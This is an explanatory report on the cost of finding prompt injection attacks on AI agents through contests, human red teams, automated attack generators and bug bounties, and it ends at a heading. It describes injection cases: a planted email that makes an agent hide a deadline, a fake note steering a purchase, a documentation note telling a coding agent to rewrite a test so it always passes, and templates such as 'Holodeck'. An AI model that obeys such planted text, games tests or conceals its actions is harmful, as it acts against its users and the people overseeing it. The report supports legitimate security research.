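# What It Costs to Find Attacks on AI Agents: Automated Generators, Human Red Teamers and Bug Bounties

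## AI agents, prompt injection and red teaming

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as email, a web browser or a terminal to carry out tasks for a user. Agents read a lot of text that neither their users nor their developers wrote. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in this text, and an agent that follows them acts for the attacker with the user's permissions. Companies that deploy agents look for these weaknesses by red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find where it fails. They hire experts, sponsor contests, reward outside researchers and run software that writes attacks automatically. These methods differ in cost, how many working attacks they find and how many of those attacks are new.

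### From planted text to harmful action

A deployed agent works in a loop. After reading the user's request, the model calls a tool, reads the result and picks its next step, until it has finished the task. In the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser, the model views pages, clicks and types much as the user would. These abilities make the agent more useful but also a more valuable target, as OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges.

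Everything reaches the model as text: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and whatever the tools return. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, pointed out that a model has no formal way to separate the instructions in that text from the data. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection and compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code. They also noted that the attack takes less skill and money than older attacks on machine-learning systems, and almost no knowledge of the model. Developers tag each piece of text with its origin, but the tags offer limited protection. According to research by Ye and colleagues that Damianakis and Psounis (2026) summarize in *AUTOPI*, a model represents injected text written in the user's style as the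 user's own, even inside tags that mark it as tool output.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker has already sent that user an email that looks like marketing but has instructions in its body. The agent's email tool returns the inbox, including the planted email, and the model treats the instructions as a command. It marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user sees a plausible summary and misses the deadline.

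The attacker needed only an email address, not access to the user's account or the model. Marking mail as read is an ordinary part of sorting an inbox, so a ban on dangerous tools would not have helped. A log of the agent's tool calls would show what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for users to inspect in practice. If the agent has other tools, the same sequence can lead to leaked files, a bank transfer or a backdoor in a company's code.

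### Indirect injection, direct injection and jailbreaks

The inbox attack is an indirect prompt injection, because the instructions sit in content that the agent reads on someone else's behalf. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the attack to try to override the developer's instructions, as when a shopper talks a store's chatbot out of its refund rules. A jailbreak also comes from the user, but it aims to get content that the model's maker trained it to refuse, such as advice on committing crimes. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained, makes these distinctions. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), jailbreaks usually concern content that endangers the public, while injections harm particular users, whose data leaks or whose files change.

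People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, as the software developer Willison (2024) complained. The confusion matters to anyone comparing prices, because readers can infer little about one kind of attack from the success rate of another. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of the automated attacker's injections, but that figure covers direct injections, not indirect ones. What follows is mainly about indirect injection.

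OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year running. Recorded incidents were relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Spending on red teaming therefore looks more like a precaution against future losses than a response to past ones.

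### Where the attacks come from

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists several sources Google uses to find attacks: specialized human red teams, automated red teaming, a reward program for outside researchers, and attacks others have already published.

Hired experts charge for their time, whether or not they find anything. In a prize contest, the organizer divides a fixed pool among successful entrants. The Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Arena, a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025, offered $40,000 in prizes, which excludes staff, platform and computing costs. A company with a bug bounty pays for each report it accepts, usually more for a more serious flaw. An attack generator is software, usually built on a language model, that writes and tests attacks automatically. Its owner pays for the computing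 power used in each attempt and, in some cases, for a large amount used in training beforehand.

In 2025 Nasr and colleagues still considered people the most effective source of tailored attacks, but they also considered large-scale human testing expensive. OpenAI similarly says that human exercises take a lot of time and cannot supply enough examples to train a resistant model. It made this argument while presenting its own alternative, GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues trained with computing power on the scale of some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

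Each reported attack also costs money to triage, because someone has to check whether the report is valid, how severe the problem is and whether it has already been reported. Gavish writes that security staff at Google reproduce every new vulnerability, compare it with earlier ones, classify it and assign it to an owner.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In tests of AI agents, the target is the agent under attack. A scenario is one test case, made up of a user's task, a place where the attacker can plant text, and a harmful goal. An attempt is one run of the target with one attack in place. Researchers measure success per attempt or per scenario, and the two rates can differ widely. An attacker who needs 50 attempts to break each of ten scenarios succeeds in 2% of attempts but 100% of scenarios. Chance also affects the results. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against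 the same models, some no longer worked.

The cheapest test replays a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on how the target or its defense responds. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defenses. The original papers for most of these defenses reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

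One of the 12 defenses, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted content to remind the model of it. Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, success rates with this kind of defense were as low as 1%. An adaptive search pushed the rate above 95%, in part by presenting the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could fulfill the user's request. Repeating the request does nothing to stop this attack, because the malicious task appears to be necessary for fulfilling it. The experiments date from October 2025 and used older models than today's, but this reasoning does not depend on the model.

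Nasr and colleagues deliberately set aside the cost of attacks. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could fail, not how much effort breaking it would take. They would count a defense as broken even if breaking it took a day on a cluster of processors. Such a defense may still be worth having if a day on that cluster costs more than the attacker stands to gain.

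### What a test attacker may see and do

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the target. A white-box attacker can read the model's internal parameters and calculate how a change in the input shifts the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, either with or without the probabilities the model assigned to them. Outsiders who attack a hosted commercial model usually see only the outputs.

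Test designers also decide how much the attacker knows about the situation:

- In the IPI Arena, contestants controlled one marked portion of a single email, file or web page. They could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew the exact action they had to provoke. They saw which tools the agent had already used, though not the full definitions of those tools.
- GPT-Red typically saw the user's latest message and the original text around the place of attack. It could query the target a limited number of times, and sometimes received the full record of the run with the model's probabilities. It could not edit privileged files, such as the user's own standing instructions to the agent.
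- Damianakis and Psounis gave their generator the user's task and the harmful goal, and let it learn from the transcript of earlier attempts. They withheld the system prompt and the model's internals.

Real attackers rarely know this much, and each failed attempt could get them caught. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That seems too strong, because the rates average over contestants of very uneven skill, so a practiced attacker could well exceed them, and the rules excluded attacks that build up over several turns. Damianakis and Psounis, who use a similar setup, are more careful. They say their numbers neither estimate real-world risk nor set an upper bound on what other kinds of attacker could achieve.

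### How a test decides that an attack worked

A program can check whether an attack succeeded if success changes the environment in a way it can detect. AgentDojo compares the simulated environment before and after the run to check, for example, whether money was transferred or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

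A simple program can't judge some things, such as whether the agent's reply gave the attack away. The IPI Arena therefore uses both a program and a language model in 32 of its 41 scenarios. The program checks for the harmful action, and the model scores the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that always include concealment, with a pass mark of 7. The organizers remove the planted text from the transcript before giving it to the model, which blocks the most obvious way to fool the judge. They based the pass mark on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this one.

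In one scenario, an agent shops for coffee, and the product page contains a fake developer's note meant to make it pick a three-pack instead of the single pack the user wanted. In the run that Dziemian and colleagues show, the agent bought the single pack. Its reply contained nothing suspicious and met the model's criteria, but the attack failed because the program found no harmful action. An attack also fails if the agent takes the harmful action but does not conceal it in its reply. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, only about half of the attacks that triggered the harmful action also passed the check on the reply. An attack must therefore meet a stricter standard to count as a success in the IPI Arena than in AgentDojo.

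### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in 2024, simulates four workplaces with working tools and invented data. Each workplace has a set of user tasks and a set of injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same workplace gave 629 scenarios at launch.

| Environment | User tasks × injection tasks | Example of a user's task | Example of an attacker's goal |
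|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 × 6 = 240 | Count today's appointments | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 21 × 5 = 105 | Invite a colleague whose address is on her website | Send another colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 × 7 = 140 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 × 9 = 144 | Pay a bill stored in a file | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |

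AgentDojo puts the attacker's text into a placeholder inside realistic content, such as the body of an email, where the agent has to read it to do its job. It includes ready-made attacks, one of which presents the harmful goal as an important message to deal with before the user's task. Researchers can replace these with their own, including adaptive attacks.

A low attack success rate can mean that the agent resisted the attacks or that it wasn't capable enough to carry out the injected tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because less capable models often failed at the attacker's task. AgentDojo therefore also allows a run in which the user directly asks for the injection task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that this run gives a baseline for what the agent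 can do at all.

AgentDojo has grown since. Damianakis and Psounis used version 1.2.2, which has 949 scenarios. All of the growth is in Workspace, which went from 240 scenarios to 560. Workspace is the hardest of the four suites for attackers, and at least one attack generator skips it. An AgentDojo score therefore means little unless the reader knows which version was used and whether Workspace was included.

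### The IPI Arena

Each scenario in the IPI Arena is a conversation already under way, with a blank for the attacker's text. The agent then takes one turn, in which it may call several tools. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involve tools for fields such as shopping, health care and finance, 15 involve writing code, and 8 have the agent operate a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The coding scenarios draw on real open-source projects and records of real coding sessions. In one, the attacker uses a note planted in a project's documentation to claim that a test is unreliable and to tell the agent to rewrite it so that it always passes.

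The contest tested models rather than finished products. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off any filters they place around their models by default, so an attack that worked in the Arena might still fail against the same model in a commercial service.

Three different tests are now called the Arena. The first is the contest, in which people attacked 13 models from 2025. The second replays successful attacks from that contest against newer models, as Anthropic and Google do in their safety reports. It is a fixed test in the sense above, even though the attacks were adaptive when people wrote them. The third uses an attack generator to create new attacks for the same scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis did this with the public release, and OpenAI did it with GPT-Red on an internal copy.

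## How to calculate the cost of finding an attack

A campaign to find attacks has a fixed cost F, incurred before the first attempt, and a marginal cost c for each attempt, so n attempts cost F + cn. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, one success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected marginal cost of a success is c/p. At $2 per attempt and a 5% success rate, that comes to $40.

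*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ratio to correct answers from language models. The ratio is infinite when a model never succeeds, so the paper also calculates the cost of using a human expert, whom it assumes to be almost always right, and takes the lower of the two costs. Red teamers can't rely on that fallback, because an expert may also fail to break a given scenario.

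At a 5% success rate, a success takes 20 attempts on average, but all 20 fail about 36% of the time, and it takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Even after a long run of failures, p may be above zero. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, failed in a constrained coding environment. If those attempts were independent and tested a single scenario, p could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence, and a success might cost as little as 67 times the price of an attempt on average.

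The ratio c/p assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. But p can rise during a campaign as attackers learn from their failures, or fall if the developer fixes weaknesses. Attempts can also be duplicates. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that their software had tested one jailbreak method by sending the same prompt 100 times to a model with random variation switched off, which amounted to a single attempt. They switched the variation on, reran everything, and now recommend checking how many of the responses differ.

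### What belongs in each cost

Most expenses have a fixed part and a part that grows with use:

| Expense | Fixed | Grows with use |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Recruiting and briefing people, building the test environment | Hours spent writing attacks |
| Prizes | A contest pool announced in advance | A bounty for each accepted report |
| Training compute | Training an attack model before the first attempt | Retraining it when the target changes |
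| Target runs | Setting up access to the target | Model and tool fees for every attempt |
| Judging | Writing and testing the success check | Running the check on every attempt |
| Triage | Setting up a process for reports | Staff time for every reported success |

A contest organizer with a fixed prize pool pays the same amount in prizes whether contestants make a thousand attempts or a hundred thousand. The organizer's accounts don't include the contestants' unpaid hours, but a company repeating the exercise with its own staff would have to pay for that time.

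The cost of target runs depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Nasr and colleagues give the example of GCG, a white-box attack that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize one short suffix. Counting all of those queries as a single attempt greatly inflates the success rate. For a similar reason, Damianakis and Psounis compared attack generators at equal compute instead of equal numbers of attempts. They also included training, which raised one generator's compute from 1.8 to at least 4.7 GPU-seconds per attempt.

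Judging gets harder as the number of attempts grows. If an automatic judge counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, a scenario that nobody can break has a 63% chance of appearing broken after 100 attempts. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none merely exploited a flaw in the scoring. A price based on computing alone leaves out that labor.

Triage cost depends on the number of successes, not attempts. If triage costs t per success, the total becomes F + cn + tpn, and the average cost per success is F/(pn) + c/p + t. More attempts lower only the fixed cost per success. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* has a similar cost model for fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. It includes a one-time cost, a cost per input, and a cost for triaging, filing and fixing each bug.

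### From attempts to scenarios

The scenario success rate at k (ASR@k) is the share of scenarios that an attacker breaks at least once within k attempts. If each attempt on a single scenario succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this pattern for individual jailbreak prompts in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*.

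The average success rate of a whole test works in this formula only if all scenarios are equally hard. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of success in half the scenarios, and that the other half are unbreakable. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts that 99.4% of scenarios will break within 100 attempts, but only 50% will. When scenarios differ in difficulty, the formula always overestimates the share that will break, because successes are concentrated in the easy ones.

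Tests of real models show the same gap. In a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If all scenarios had been equally hard, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38% and 99%. For Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If all scenarios had been equally hard, attackers would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

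The cost of finding an attack also depends on the mix of easy and hard scenarios. If testers try 100 scenarios from the half-and-half example and stop work on each at its first success or after 100 attempts, the 50 breakable scenarios take about ten attempts each, or 500 in all, and the 50 unbreakable ones take 5,000. That is 110 attempts per broken scenario, compared with the 20 suggested by the average success rate. Stopping after 20 attempts instead lowers the figure to about 33 but misses six of the 50 breakable scenarios. A buyer who only wants examples of working attacks should therefore give up early on hard scenarios, but one who wants to know how much of the system is vulnerable needs to keep trying.

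Per-attempt and per-scenario figures can rank two defenses in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests against Gemma-2-9B, an older open model. A defense called SAGE, which has the model check each request before answering, stopped 99.8% of attempts, while a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. About 20 attempts in 10,000 therefore got past SAGE, compared with 440 for the classifier. Yet the attacker eventually succeeded with 12 requests against SAGE and ten against the classifier. For an attacker who pays per attempt, each success would cost about a twentieth as much against the classifier, but slightly fewer requests would succeed.

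### Estimating the cost of a larger campaign

Testers can rarely make as many attempts as a determined attacker, so they extrapolate from the attempts they can make. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the chance of a single scenario remaining unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But if enough scenarios have attack success rates close to zero, the unbroken share of the whole set falls only as a power law, roughly A × k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and A and b are constants. With b = 0.5, each halving of the unbroken share takes four times as many attempts. Llama 3 8B, one of the models they examined, had no such group of very hard scenarios, and its unbroken share fell faster than any power law.

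Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They make a few attempts at each harmful request and fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success rates across requests. One parameter of the curve, α, determines how quickly the unbroken share falls with more attempts, as b does above. If a share u of requests is still unbroken after n attempts, their method predicts that a share u × (n/N)^α will remain unbroken after N attempts.

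A simpler method than fitting a curve is to estimate each request's success rate, p, separately and calculate its chance of breaking within k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^k. This method gives estimates that are too low, because it treats every request that never broke in the small test as unbreakable. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, it used 100 attempts per request to predict that 77% of requests would break within 1,000 attempts. The true figure was 93%, and the fitted curve gave 89%. Over 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 12 percentage points for the simple method and 1.7 for the curve. These attacks were jailbreaks, but the statistics would work the same way for injections if the scenarios varied in difficulty in a similar way.

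The forecast can also be used in reverse to estimate how many attempts, and therefore what budget, a desired success rate requires. In three cases with a target of 95%, Feng and colleagues' estimates from 200 attempts per request were off by 4% to 19%. By their formula, a smaller α means slower progress and a larger budget, so their comment that a small α makes a high success rate cheap to reach is backwards.

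The two later figures for Opus 4.5 allow a rough calculation of this kind. The unbroken share fell from 66.4% at ten attempts to 37% at 100, so a tenfold increase in attempts cut it by a little under half. If another tenfold increase cut it by the same proportion, 1,000 attempts would break about 79%. The last 16 percentage points would then take 900 more attempts and cost nine times as much as the first 100.

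Two data points are weak evidence for such a forecast, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. A power law also can't hold forever on a fixed set of scenarios. The curve eventually speeds up as the hardest scenarios are broken, unless some are unbreakable, in which case it stays below 100%.

The best method can also depend on how many attempts the budget allows. Feng and colleagues found that randomly changing letters and capitals succeeded on fewer requests to GPT-4.1-mini than a model trained to write attacks on the first attempt, but on more requests by the 15th. A price per success based on single attempts would have favored the trained model, even though it breaks fewer requests in a long campaign.

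### Successes, scenarios, techniques and severe findings

The cost of finding an attack depends on what the buyer counts. Cost per success is the campaign's total cost divided by the number of attempts that worked, including repeated successes on the same easy scenario. Cost per broken scenario divides the same total by the number of scenarios broken at least once, which suits a company that wants to know how many of its agent's tasks an attacker can hijack.

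The cost per distinct technique is the total cost divided by the number of different ways of building an injection that were found. A company that wants to train its next model on the attacks may care most about this figure, since a model trained on a thousand variations of one trick learns little about other tricks. The figure depends on how finely the techniques are divided, so two costs per technique are comparable only if they use the same list of techniques.

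The cost per severe valid finding counts only attacks that survive triage and could do real damage. If a share v of successes is valid, and a share s of the valid ones is severe, the marginal cost is (c/p + t)/(vs). The adjustment can be large. With SAGE in place, Zhang and colleagues' strongest attack got harmful content for 67, 22 and 15 of the 100 requests on three open models. Only 24, 8 and 1 of those answers had specific, usable details. A severe result therefore cost almost three times as much as a harmful one on the first two models. The third model gave only one severe result, which is too few to estimate a cost.

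### Why discovery curves flatten

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct finds against the number of attempts. It rises steeply at first, when almost every success is new, and flattens as successes start to repeat earlier ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares software testing to an ecologist's survey of a rain forest. The first hundred insects caught may belong to dozens of species, but the ten-thousandth probably belongs to a common species the ecologist has already recorded.

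Suppose a share q of all attempts produces a working attack with a certain technique. The chance that this technique is still missing after n attempts is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that the next attempt is the first to find it is q(1 − q)^n. Adding this up over all techniques gives U, the chance that the next attempt finds any new technique. If each attempt costs c, the next new technique costs about c/U. Nobody knows the individual shares, but the Good–Turing estimate approximates U without them, by dividing the number of techniques seen exactly once by the number of attempts. If five techniques have turned up exactly once in 1,000 attempts, U is about 0.5%, and the next new technique should take about 200 attempts. If only one technique has turned up exactly once in those 1,000 attempts, the estimate rises to 1,000 more attempts.

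These estimates assume random sampling, but a good attack generator favors approaches that have worked before. Böhme tested similar estimates on a fuzzer that also adapts to its earlier results, and still found them reasonably accurate.

The flattening can be drastic. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, they found the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug within a fixed time took exponentially more machines. If every further bug requires a doubling, ten further bugs require 1,024 times as many machines. A language model may avoid some of this flattening because it can follow an instruction to try something different. In Damianakis and Psounis's tests, a strategy that kept rewriting one template found nothing new after about 100 attempts per scenario, while one that worked through a list of techniques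 continued to find new attacks.

A curve can flatten while there is still more to find. Microsoft gives the example of a program with two groups of bugs, one far rarer than the other. The curve levels off once the fuzzer has found the common group, and the data shows no sign of the rare group until the fuzzer has run long enough to hit it. The curve also depends on the fuzzer as much as on the program. A new fuzzer a few lines long sometimes finds many bugs that a sophisticated one missed over millions of runs, so Microsoft recommends running two fuzzers for one month rather than one fuzzer for two months. For the same reason, it makes sense to spend on a second, different source of attacks once the curve for the first has flattened.

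Microsoft also suggests stopping when the cost of finding and handling the next bug exceeds the cost of responding to a vulnerability multiplied by the chance that outsiders discover or exploit it. If a response would cost $100,000 and that chance is 10%, it is worth spending up to $10,000 to find and handle the next bug.

### A worked example with invented prices

Suppose a company can choose between a human red team and an attack generator. The red team costs $10,000 to set up and $250 per successful attack. The generator costs $200,000 to build and train, and $0.50 per successful attack. These numbers are invented, and the costs per successful attack leave out triage for now.

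| Successes | Humans, total | Humans, per success | Generator, total | Generator, per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $35,000 | $350 | $200,050 | $2,000.50 |
| 762 | $200,500 | $263 | $200,381 | $263 |
| 10,000 | $2,510,000 | $251 | $205,000 | $20.50 |

The humans and the generator cost the same when 10,000 + 250s = 200,000 + 0.5s, where s is the number of successes. This happens at about 762 successes. The humans are cheaper below that number and the generator is cheaper above it. Adding the same triage cost to every success doesn't change the break-even point, because it raises both totals equally.

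Now suppose the company wants new techniques, which appear in one of every 20 human successes and one of every 500 generator successes. Before triage, the marginal cost of a new technique is 20 × $250 = $5,000 from the humans and 500 × $0.50 = $250 from the generator. But someone has to read every success to find the new techniques. If triage costs $20 per success, the marginal cost rises to 20 × $270 = $5,400 for the humans and 500 × $20.50 = $10,250 for the generator. The humans are cheaper when triage costs more than about $9.90 per success. At $20 per success, if a new technique is worth $10,000 to the company, it should hire the humans and leave the generator off.

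Fixed costs put the generator at a further disadvantage. Even without triage costs, it would have to find 40 new techniques to recover its higher set-up cost, and the list that Damianakis and Psounis use has only 34. The example also keeps the shares of new techniques constant, but they would fall for both sources if the discovery curve flattened.

The company could lower the triage bill by having software sort the successes first. If sorting costs $0.05 each and staff examine only the one that looks new, a new technique from the generator costs 500 × $0.55 + $20 = $295. The cost from humans falls only to about $5,021, so the generator is again far cheaper for each additional new technique. This works only if the software can distinguish a new technique from an old one in different words, because staff will never see a new technique that it files as a duplicate.

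## What human red teamers and prize contests cost and find

Organizers of prize contests often publish the prize pool and the results, so contests are a good source of real prices. The figures for the IPI Arena contest of late 2025 are especially detailed.

### Results of the IPI Arena contest

For three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. They could try an attack, read the agent's reply and revise the attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. About one in 31 attempts and one in eight submissions succeeded. Working attacks that contestants never submitted count as failures, so the true success rate may be slightly higher.

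Per-attempt success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. These rates cover 37 scenarios and exclude four that the organizers had used in a pilot round. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with everyday tools such as email and shopping (4.8%), followed by agents operating a graphical interface (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real coding sessions. If so, contests with simulated tools may make agents look more vulnerable than they are.

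The prize money comes to about $0.15 per attempt and $4.63 per success. Spreading it evenly over all attempts gives a rough price for each model:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 19,600 | 12,000 |
| Success rate per attempt | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Scenarios broken | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 |
| Prize money per success | $1.73 | about $29 |
| Prize money per broken scenario | $78 | $136 |

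A successful attack on Opus 4.5 cost about 17 times as much as one on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the cost per scenario broken was less than twice as high. Almost all of the roughly 1,700 successful attacks on Gemini were in scenarios that someone had already broken.

The expensive successes also often worked on other models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model in the contest. The 44 that had originally broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of those that had originally broken Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that wants attacks that work on many models may therefore learn more from a few dozen successes against a resistant model than from thousands against a weak one.

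Some successes were partly luck. When the organizers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If only half of all successes are repeatable, the prize money comes to about $9.25 per repeatable attack.

### What the prize money leaves out

A company could not buy attacks for $4.63 each, because most contestants worked for little or no pay, and somebody also had to build the scenarios, run the models, judge the submissions and maintain the platform. In the table below, only the prize pool is a reported figure; the rest are assumptions invented to show which costs could matter.

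| Cost | Assumption | Total | Per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes | Reported pool | $40,000 | $4.63 |
| Contestants' time | One minute per attempt at $50 an hour | $226,000 | $26.17 |
| Scenario design | One week per scenario at $4,000 a week | $164,000 | $18.96 |
| Target runs | $0.05 per attempt | $13,600 | $1.57 |
| Judging | $0.02 per submission | $1,400 | $0.16 |

The total is about $445,000, which is 11 times the prize money and works out to $51 per success. It depends mostly on how long an attempt takes. If each attempt takes three minutes instead of one, the cost per success roughly doubles to $104.

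OpenAI and others later reused the scenarios to test attack generators, so it would be unfair to charge the full cost of designing them to one contest. Judging looks cheap because software did it and because contestants did the first round of sorting for free. They submitted only a quarter of their attempts, so the organizers didn't have to judge the rest.

### Why successes rose in a straight line

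For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. These totals include successes that reuse an old idea, so they can keep rising while the discovery curves described above, which show only distinct finds, flatten.

If a contestant finds a template that works in 5% of attempts, every 1,000 attempts with it will produce about 50 successes. Total successes then rise in a straight line with the number of attempts, even though all of them come from one idea.

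Contestants could reuse a trick that worked on one model against 12 others and in dozens of scenarios, and the second main wave added new scenarios. The organizers removed only exact duplicates aimed at the same model and scenario, so a contestant could change a single word and score another success.

In one template, which Dziemian and colleagues call Holodeck, the attacker tells the model that it is inside a simulation and presents the attack text as the control panel. One person wrote all 63 successful versions, which were nearly identical and worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Each of the next three most widely applicable templates also came from a single person. Successes against two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, began to climb faster when contestants discovered templates like these. New ideas may therefore be easier to detect from changes in the pace of successes than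 from a steady pace.

Copying templates almost word for word can't fully explain the steady success rate, though, because the five templates that worked most widely account for only 117 successes. Contestants can also reuse an idea in different words, which a search for similar text would miss. Dziemian and colleagues sorted all the attempts into just 27 strategies, such as faking the model's own reasoning or claiming an emergency, with an average of four strategies per attempt. The success rate could also stay steady if contestants get better while the easy targets run out.

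*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) warns that a larger number of attacks may be the same attack repeated. A contest organizer who pays for every success risks paying for the same idea many times. Paying only for the first use of a technique would avoid this, but someone would have to decide what counts as a new technique.

The top 50 contestants accounted for about 88% of attempts and about 88% of successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while the other 414 averaged 2.5 successes. If the most active contestants were largely the same people as the most successful ones, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and had more successes because they made far more attempts. They may also have chosen harder targets, which would hide an advantage in skill.

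### Earlier contests

Such contests go back at least to HackAPrompt, which collected more than 600,000 prompts against much older language models in 2023. Gray Swan held its first Arena contest in 2024, in which contestants tried to get harmful answers from chatbots. In March 2025 the security vendor Pangea ran a chatbot contest with a smaller prize pool but more participants (Gamble, 2025, *Pangea Unveils Definitive Study on GenAI Vulnerabilities*).

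The closest comparison to the IPI Arena is the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which Gray Swan held with the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded.

| Contest | Targets | Prize pool | Participants | Attempts | Prize money per participant | Prize money per attempt |
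|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Arena contest, 2024 | Chatbots | $40,000 | 631 | 100,000 | $63 | $0.40 |
| Pangea, March 2025 | Chatbots | $10,000 | over 800 | over 300,000 | under $13 | $0.03 |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, spring 2025 | Agents | $171,800 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | about $86 | $0.10 |
| IPI Arena, late 2025 | Agents | $40,000 | 464 | 271,588 | $86 | $0.15 |

The prize money per attempt varies more than tenfold. It depends on how many people enter and how hard they try, so it is not a market price.

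Prizes came to $2.77 per success in the spring 2025 contest, compared with $4.63 in the IPI Arena. The success rates were similar, at 3.4% and 3.2%, so the difference comes almost entirely from the number of attempts per prize dollar. The contests also counted different things, since the spring contest included direct as well as indirect injections, while most IPI Arena scenarios required the agent to conceal the attack.

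Zou and colleagues also report success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. Their combined rate is 12.7%, much higher than the 3.4% that follows from the contest's totals, so they must have calculated it on a different basis. The rates still suggest that indirect attacks were considerably more likely to work than direct ones, but they aren't suitable for a cost calculation.

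Contestants broke every model in every scenario, a total of 968 combinations at about $177 each. Gray Swan (2025) reports that the top five contestants each had 924 unique breaks and that speed broke the tie. Since 924 is 22 times 42, they may all have reached the maximum that the rankings allowed. The scenarios were too easy to show which of these contestants was better at finding attacks, so the rankings separated them only by speed.

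The top ten participants earned between $2,555 and $9,262 each. Together they earned about $53,700, which was 31% of the prize pool and roughly $6 for each of their unique breaks. Only 161 of the almost 2,000 participants won any money.

Gray Swan set aside $10,000 of the pool for examples of models refusing harmless requests and $5,000 for newcomers who scored their first success. Excluding the $10,000 lowers the prize money per success from $2.77 to $2.61. But the pool doesn't include the work of UK AISI, whose experts reviewed every appeal against the automatic judge.

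### IPI Black

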